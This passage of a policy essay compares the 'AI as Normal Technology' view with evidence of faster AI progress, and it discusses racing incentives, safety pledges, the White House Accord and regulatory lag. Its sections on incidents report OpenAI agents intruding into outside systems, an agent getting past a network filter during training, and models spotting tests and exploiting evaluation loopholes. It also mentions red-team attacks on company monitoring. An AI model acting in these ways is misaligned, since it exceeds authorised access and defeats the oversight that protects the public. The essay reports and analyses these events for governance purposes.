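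If capability differs from power, people can try to prevent loss of control either by stopping a capable system from acquiring much power or by relying on alignment to keep a powerful one from acting against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment and think limiting power is more practical.

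"AI as Normal Technology" favors methods from older branches of engineering over having a person approve every action. That reviewer would soon approve actions without checking them, or a competitor with no reviewer would win the business. Auditors can instead test a system before and during use, and monitors can alert people when it behaves oddly. "Least privilege", a rule from computer security, gives a program access only to what its task requires. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and designers can make its actions reversible. The paper predicts that specifying and supervising AI work will take up a growing share of human jobs. It expects the market to encourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

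This last step is the weakest. The paper acknowledges that firms will always be tempted to hand AI larger tasks from end to end, and it relies on the resulting errors to discourage them. That works only if the errors are visible and survivable. Its focus on products in use also fits badly with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. METR describes the intrusion as the work of OpenAI agents that coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents were still in a company evaluation, and no customer or sector regulator had yet had a say.

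### Resilience instead of restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and use resilience as their general approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, with many separate defences close to where harm would occur. Suppose a model becomes good at finding flaws in hospital software. A government could try to restrict who may build such models, but one that relied on resilience would assume that some attackers will get one anyway, and would pay for faster repairs, working backups and staff who can run a ward on paper for a week.

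Existing regulators would do much of this work, each in its own sector. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have long competed by cutting safety, as they did in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and that this ends once regulation makes them bear the cost of their own accidents. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these results. A few companies are a small sample, though, and regulators can see a crash on a public street much more easily than a mistake inside a laboratory.

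They oppose drastic limits on development because these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The likely harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality, and a policy that concentrated AI in fewer hands would worsen them. Concentration also makes accidents worse. An error in an AI agent that ran almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, while the same error in one of fifty competing agents would do far less damage.

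Resilience suits harms that people can survive and learn from. After the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading, and markets carried on. Researchers who treat AI governance as a high priority give most weight to catastrophes after which no such repair would be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems are unlikely to acquire enough power to cause one. Their policy of resilience therefore depends heavily on that forecast.

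### What they have written since

After the response to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology. In a guide for the newsletter, they explained that they were shifting their focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. The guide clears up common misunderstandings and compares their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. They had also published two follow-up essays and planned to finish a book in late 2026 for publication in 2027.

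Their newer work focuses on the gap between models and products. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a February paper they co-wrote with others, which proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applies the stages to programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who build simple apps for themselves are the early adopters. The last stage, adaptation, would be software tailored to each person.

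*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish the rebuttal's author admits to sharing. Even if that is so, the measurements are a better guide to whether the essay is right.

### How long a task can AI complete?

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values that METR's data file contained on 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

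| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The intervals are wide because METR can only set upper and lower bounds on a model's ability if the model fails some of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest ones. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that METR's David Rein told readers to take the warning about "extremely noisy" measurements literally. The jump from one model to the next may therefore be much larger or smaller than it looks.

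Each side can find support in the table. The horizon is four to ten times shorter at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent, which is the gap Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and a hospital would want far more than 80 per cent. But reliability is improving, and the central estimates for both horizons grew three- to fourfold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

The tasks also limit what METR's benchmark can show. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark has so many methodological faults that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's own research from August 2025 partly supports this, finding that AI systems often wrote code that passed automatic scoring but was not ready to use because of poor test coverage, formatting or quality. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to benchmarks in general. GPT-4 reportedly scored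 in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but this revealed little about legal practice, since the exam rewards recall and a good legal filing has no single correct answer.

### AI research inside Anthropic

The strongest new evidence for rapid change concerns AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd judged it too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power might have caused it.

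METR addressed that doubt on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. For about 11 weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

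The 1.9 figure includes progress from all causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the effects simply add together, that is roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. People still run the research, and AI mostly assists them. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

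METR said the estimate could be wrong. The index covers work that is easy to grade, so it may exaggerate gains on messier tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

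Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it access and computing credits.

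Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In April, Redwood Research had already asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the exact question was in an earlier survey and how long people spent answering it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that such a survey gave little support to Anthropic's conclusions about the risks of automated research.

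Output is also hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. Those tools are now old, and METR had to redesign its second study because widespread AI use had distorted the selection of participants. Its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR advises readers to doubt this figure.

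Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI development to become automated gradually, which is compatible with METR's description of researchers with very good assistants. They also listed possible limits on progress in methods, such as computing costs and researchers crowding around the same ideas. If METR is right, these limits have not stopped Anthropic from going faster. This does not weaken their argument that AI diffuses slowly, but the laboratory is a special case. The people who use the tool also build it, they can rearrange their own work in a week, and a failed experiment does not harm a patient, as a mistake in a hospital could. Most of the obstacles to adoption that their essay describes are therefore missing in the one workplace where faster adoption could produce more capable AI.

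### Adoption and forecasts

Outside the laboratories, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, although their best figures are from August 2024. By then 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, a faster uptake than that of personal computers. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Coding agents have improved greatly since, and Todd thought in May 2026 that frontier developers' revenue was accelerating. But Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, also from May, argued that record scores on autonomy would not by themselves persuade American companies to hand over control.

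Forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects differ by decades. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, a simple model in METR's notes projected 99 per cent automation of AI research by about 2032. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

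Some of the spread comes from definitions. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect AI to have barely changed hospitals by then.

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to be too cautious. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and wrote weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that those on software engineering already looked much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Predictions about what those capabilities would mean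 have often been too bold. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards general machine intelligence in two months.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Both camps expect new benchmark records, so another record is weak evidence for either view. Slow adoption in hospitals is also weak evidence against rapid automation in laboratories, since both could happen at once. The observations in the table would be more informative.

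| What to watch | Fits an ordinary technology | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress inside frontier developers | The speed-up levels off near two, or falls | It keeps rising, and AI systems make major training advances on their own |
| Reliability | Firms still need people to check long tasks | Agents do weeks of varied work with errors as rare as a professional's |
| Hospitals, courts and other high-stakes settings | Change takes decades | AI takes over whole functions within a few years, without a rise in accidents |
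| Forecasts of elections and other geopolitical events | Trained human teams keep up | AI clearly and repeatedly beats them |
| Control failures | Monitoring and access limits contain them | Systems defeat several independent safeguards at once |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves proposed the test on geopolitical forecasting. They similarly predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A system that raised more for charity than a human fundraiser would not refute this, because people often give willingly. They did not settle how to count known human weaknesses, such as limited patience, which leaves some room for dispute.

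Measurement will not improve automatically. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the abilities useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Public models also show progress only after a delay. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released.

### Measures that both camps can support

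Independent access to developers' data is useful whether or not AI is an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty, and METR's study shows how much of the relevant evidence companies hold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have endorsed giving evaluators access like an employee's. Such access would reduce public uncertainty more if developers could not delete the evidence.

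Stronger monitoring of AI agents is another shared aim. It is one of the forms of control that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, and people who fear losing control of AI need it to catch early signs of that happening. Current monitoring still needs improvement. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

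Access controls, incident reporting, technical expertise in government and better defences for hospitals and power grids also make sense under either forecast, and none of them requires a licence to train a model. The two camps disagree about measures that restrict development itself, such as licensing, limits on open weights and pauses. Narayanan and Kapoor believe such restrictions would concentrate power in order to prevent an unlikely outcome. Someone who expects the speed-up at Anthropic to compound would reply that society may not have decades to build its defences.

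## Why not leave safety to the companies?

Frontier developers are the obvious candidates to do the monitoring and testing that both camps favour. They know their models better than any official does, and a disaster could ruin them and would harm their staff along with everyone else. If companies took enough care without outside pressure, new institutions would add cost and delay for little benefit.

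The usual answer is that markets can fail. Firms that each sensibly pursue their own interest may still produce a result that is bad for the public. In one interpretation, from an essay in Lawfare, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts government intervention only in such cases. Frontier AI has four features that could lead companies to spend too little on safety.

### Where the market falls short

Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, lists several systems that OpenAI's agents entered in mid-2026, including Australia's Medicare portal and systems belonging to Hugging Face and two American government agencies. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions at the American agencies, and an independent laboratory, Transluce, discovered them. A company counts its own losses when it decides how much to spend on precautions,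 and outsiders who don't know about an intrusion cannot add to those losses by complaining or suing.

Buyers also struggle to judge safety. A customer can compare two models' prices and coding ability in an afternoon, but cannot tell whether either would help someone make a weapon or would behave differently when unobserved. Even Anthropic's testers find this hard when a model picks up signs that it is being tested. If buyers cannot tell which product was developed more carefully, its developer cannot charge more for it.

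A firm cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $9 billion better off overall but the company $900 million worse off. Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, could cover more of the damage, but much of that value would vanish in the same disaster, and no company could compensate anyone for human extinction.

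Finally, rivals gain when one firm is careful. Anthropic made this argument against pausing alone in June 2026, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Release dates can also discourage caution inside a company. Görgen cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI employees warned managers that new models were poorly monitored during tests. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

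### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of rivalry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as planned with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

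A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher maximum µ makes skill count for more relative to risk-taking, because capabilities vary more widely and a team gains less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

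Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at *s* = 0.9, so each wins half the time. One team considers cutting its safety by 0.01:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.9 more to the team than losing, so it gains about 0.006.
- In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, disaster becomes 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005.

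The team gains more than it loses from the cut, and its rival reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until *s* = 0.75, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are each 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 25 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen complete safety, so neither benefits from the added risk. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

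Disaster becomes more likely when teams know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets *s* at half that capability in this example. Even the strongest possible team chooses only *s* = 0.75, weaker ones take more risk, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader sets *s* equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses *s* = 0.3, because if it chose a higher value, a rival with no precautions would overtake it. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.5.

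| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column of the table. Outside the table, more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because the winner of a crowded race is then probably strong, and strong teams are cautious. With µ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 0.5 per cent with five teams and about 2.1 per cent with two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would usually help to build trust between teams or merge them, and to favour technical approaches in which recklessness gains little.

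Several of the model's assumptions could fail, so its percentages are not forecasts. Safety may not always slow a company down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to reject poorly controlled AI, and if they are right, some precautions raise a company's score. The model also has a single winner, whereas real developers overtake one another every few months and stay in business. It assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, so the formulas could understate the danger from an overconfident team. It also leaves out laws, lawsuits and agreements. Still, the model shows that rivalry alone can produce a high risk of disaster, which makes the race a structural risk.

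### Reputation, liability and the "race to the top"

Real companies face pressures that the model leaves out. A company with a bad reputation can lose customers and staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publicly grades AI companies' safety practices to create such pressure.

Liability gives companies a direct financial reason to be careful. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who heads a White House task force on AI, on products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." A legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawsuits work best when the victim can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay, so they are least useful against the largest disasters.

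*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for corporate leadership. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that a responsible practice is feasible, since competition then pushes others to adopt it. His main evidence is from recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

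Amodei also claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and some of its commercial lead for its mission. In one public example, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost a contract as a result. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz sees that concession as the main problem. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages rivals to compete on both. He thinks this isn't worthwhile if even the leading company's safety practices are still far from adequate, as he believes they are. He likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the companies they reject. He also notes, as Amodei acknowledges, that a company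 in second place can still set an example.

Events support part of Amodei's account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has yet provided full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition for staff and good publicity seems able to spread a promise quickly, but whether a company keeps the promise depends on what it must give up to do so.

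### How the promises have fared

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers pledged to write safety frameworks. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated such frameworks. Legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States, so the pledge may not be the only reason. The index also found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

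The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Its staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best, and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

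| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

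If companies were competing to be safer, their grades should be rising, but between the two editions only Meta's rose and four companies' fell. The institute also added two indicators and one expert between editions, so small changes mean little. But the grades themselves are also low, and they are lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

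The grades have other weaknesses. The institute cannot always distinguish poor practice from secrecy, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so that indicator measures agreement with a policy as much as safe conduct. Mistral, which publishes open-weight models and finished last, objected that the framework does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

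Companies can also hide incidents that should affect their reputations. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion in August 2026 but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI left the intrusion out of a list of incidents it published alongside its own reporting protocol.

### The promise to pause

The clearest reversal came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. As Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In his view, a pause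 by one company would not make the world safer while others continued at speed.

The racing model only partly supports Kaplan. In the earlier case of two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, suppose one binds itself to complete safety and its rival believes it. The rival's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.75 to about 0.90, because it no longer needs to cut as many corners. The risk of disaster falls from 25 per cent to about 5, and the careful team still wins roughly 44 per cent of the time.

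Real developers know a good deal about one another, and in the model the careful team does badly under full information. A leader that is 0.3 ahead and commits to complete safety loses the race. The risk still falls from 70 per cent to about 30, because the rival can win without taking every possible risk. In the model, then, Kaplan's argument explains how a pause would hurt Anthropic better than it explains how a pause would affect everyone else. The benefit depends on the rival believing the promise, and the rival has little reason to believe a policy that the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

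The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies now made a pause depend on their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms that each can check. Their proposals do not define what would start or end the pause.

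Many of the companies' own staff want government help. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a statement these workers signed in July 2026, along with Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories said the world lacks the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

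### The pauses of 2026

Companies did halt some work that year, though no law required it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI put a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

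On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Expensive delays like these are evidence that competition does not always override caution. But OpenAI's halts came after failures, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to resume. The September escape also happened weeks after OpenAI had announced new safeguards. Anthropic's interruption did not cause a lasting slowdown, since METR measured an acceleration there in October.

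### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

- Controls during training and deployment that cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
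- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has faults repaired.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

The Accord is voluntary. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Görgen mainly objects that no public authority receives the reports. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break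 them but did not say what those would be.

The Accord does the most to address rivalry between the companies. If all six pay for audits, none falls behind the others by doing so. But they cannot see one another's results, so each has to trust that the others' audits are as strict as its own. The results are not published, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer product. Outsiders gain no new right to compensation, and a company still cannot lose more than its assets. External auditors could find faults that internal teams miss, which is an improvement if boards act on what they learn.

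The administration has since gone beyond the text. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton leads, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton has said it is considering mandatory incident reports. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December the task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

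## Why act before the evidence is complete?

Companies' own precautions leave gaps that governments could fill, but nobody can yet say how large the danger is. Legislators may write the wrong rule if they act now, or be too late if they wait. Researchers who call AI governance urgent generally think being too late would be worse.

### Two dilemmas

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily control a technology while it is new, but don't yet know which effects to worry about. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge concluded that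 decision-makers should prefer choices they can easily correct later.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks.

Waiting helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime, and some of that evidence is becoming harder to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

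### Reasons to start early

Institutions take years to build. A government cannot recruit hundreds of people who understand frontier models in the week after a disaster, and it can lose the ones it has. The American government's testing body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In its briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how CAISSI's mission has changed since it was renamed, and how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. Any law that relied on CAISSI would depend on its mission, capacity and independence.

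Early choices are also hard to reverse. A product becomes harder to withdraw as more people and businesses depend on it, and by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Some choices, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed.

Institutions can be just as durable. GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance* says much of the field's work is preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create lasting institutions that shape later decisions. Such an institution could be a new regulator, a treaty or a company's board structure, if later decisions have to go through it. It must restrict what people do today but leave them free to adjust as circumstances change. GovAI's profile of Allan Dafoe lists the essay among his publications and gives his current post as director of frontier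 safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a company that these institutions would govern.

Finally, governments in a crisis tend to use the plans they already have. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded American surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had sought several of those powers for years. Legislators had little time to design anything new, so they relied heavily on earlier drafts.

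### How far law falls behind

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, shows how long legislation can take even when a government starts early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | Months since proposal | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | 0 | ChatGPT is 19 months away |
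| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 32 | GPT-4 has been out for nine months |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | METR has yet to publish its first time horizons |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 | METR publishes them a month later |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month before |
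| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses apply | 79 | OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher three months later |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 87 | |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

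METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, is a rough measure of AI progress over this period. It doubled about every seven months, so it grew roughly fiftyfold between the Commission's proposal and the Act's entry into force. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace, if models can do one-hour tasks when drafting of a law starts, they would be able to do 64-hour tasks when the law applies 24 months later, compared with about 11-hour tasks at the older pace.

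Suppose Congress wants rules in place before AI systems can complete a month of skilled work, about 167 hours. If it starts in January 2027 and takes two years, the rules will apply from January 2029. METR's central estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was 17.4 hours. From there, models would reach 167 hours by May 2027 at the faster pace and by March 2028 at the slower one. Even if the estimate were 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's wide confidence interval, models would reach 167 hours by around October 2028 at the slower pace, still before the rules applied. A slowdown in AI progress could give Congress enough time.

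Harm does not necessarily grow in proportion to the horizon, and the effect of the lag depends on the rule. The postponed European duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, where adoption is often slow. Delaying them leaves people exposed to unfair decisions for another 16 months but probably has little effect on the risk of losing control of a frontier model. The same delay would be more serious for rules on AI research inside frontier laboratories, where METR has already measured an acceleration.

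### The case for waiting

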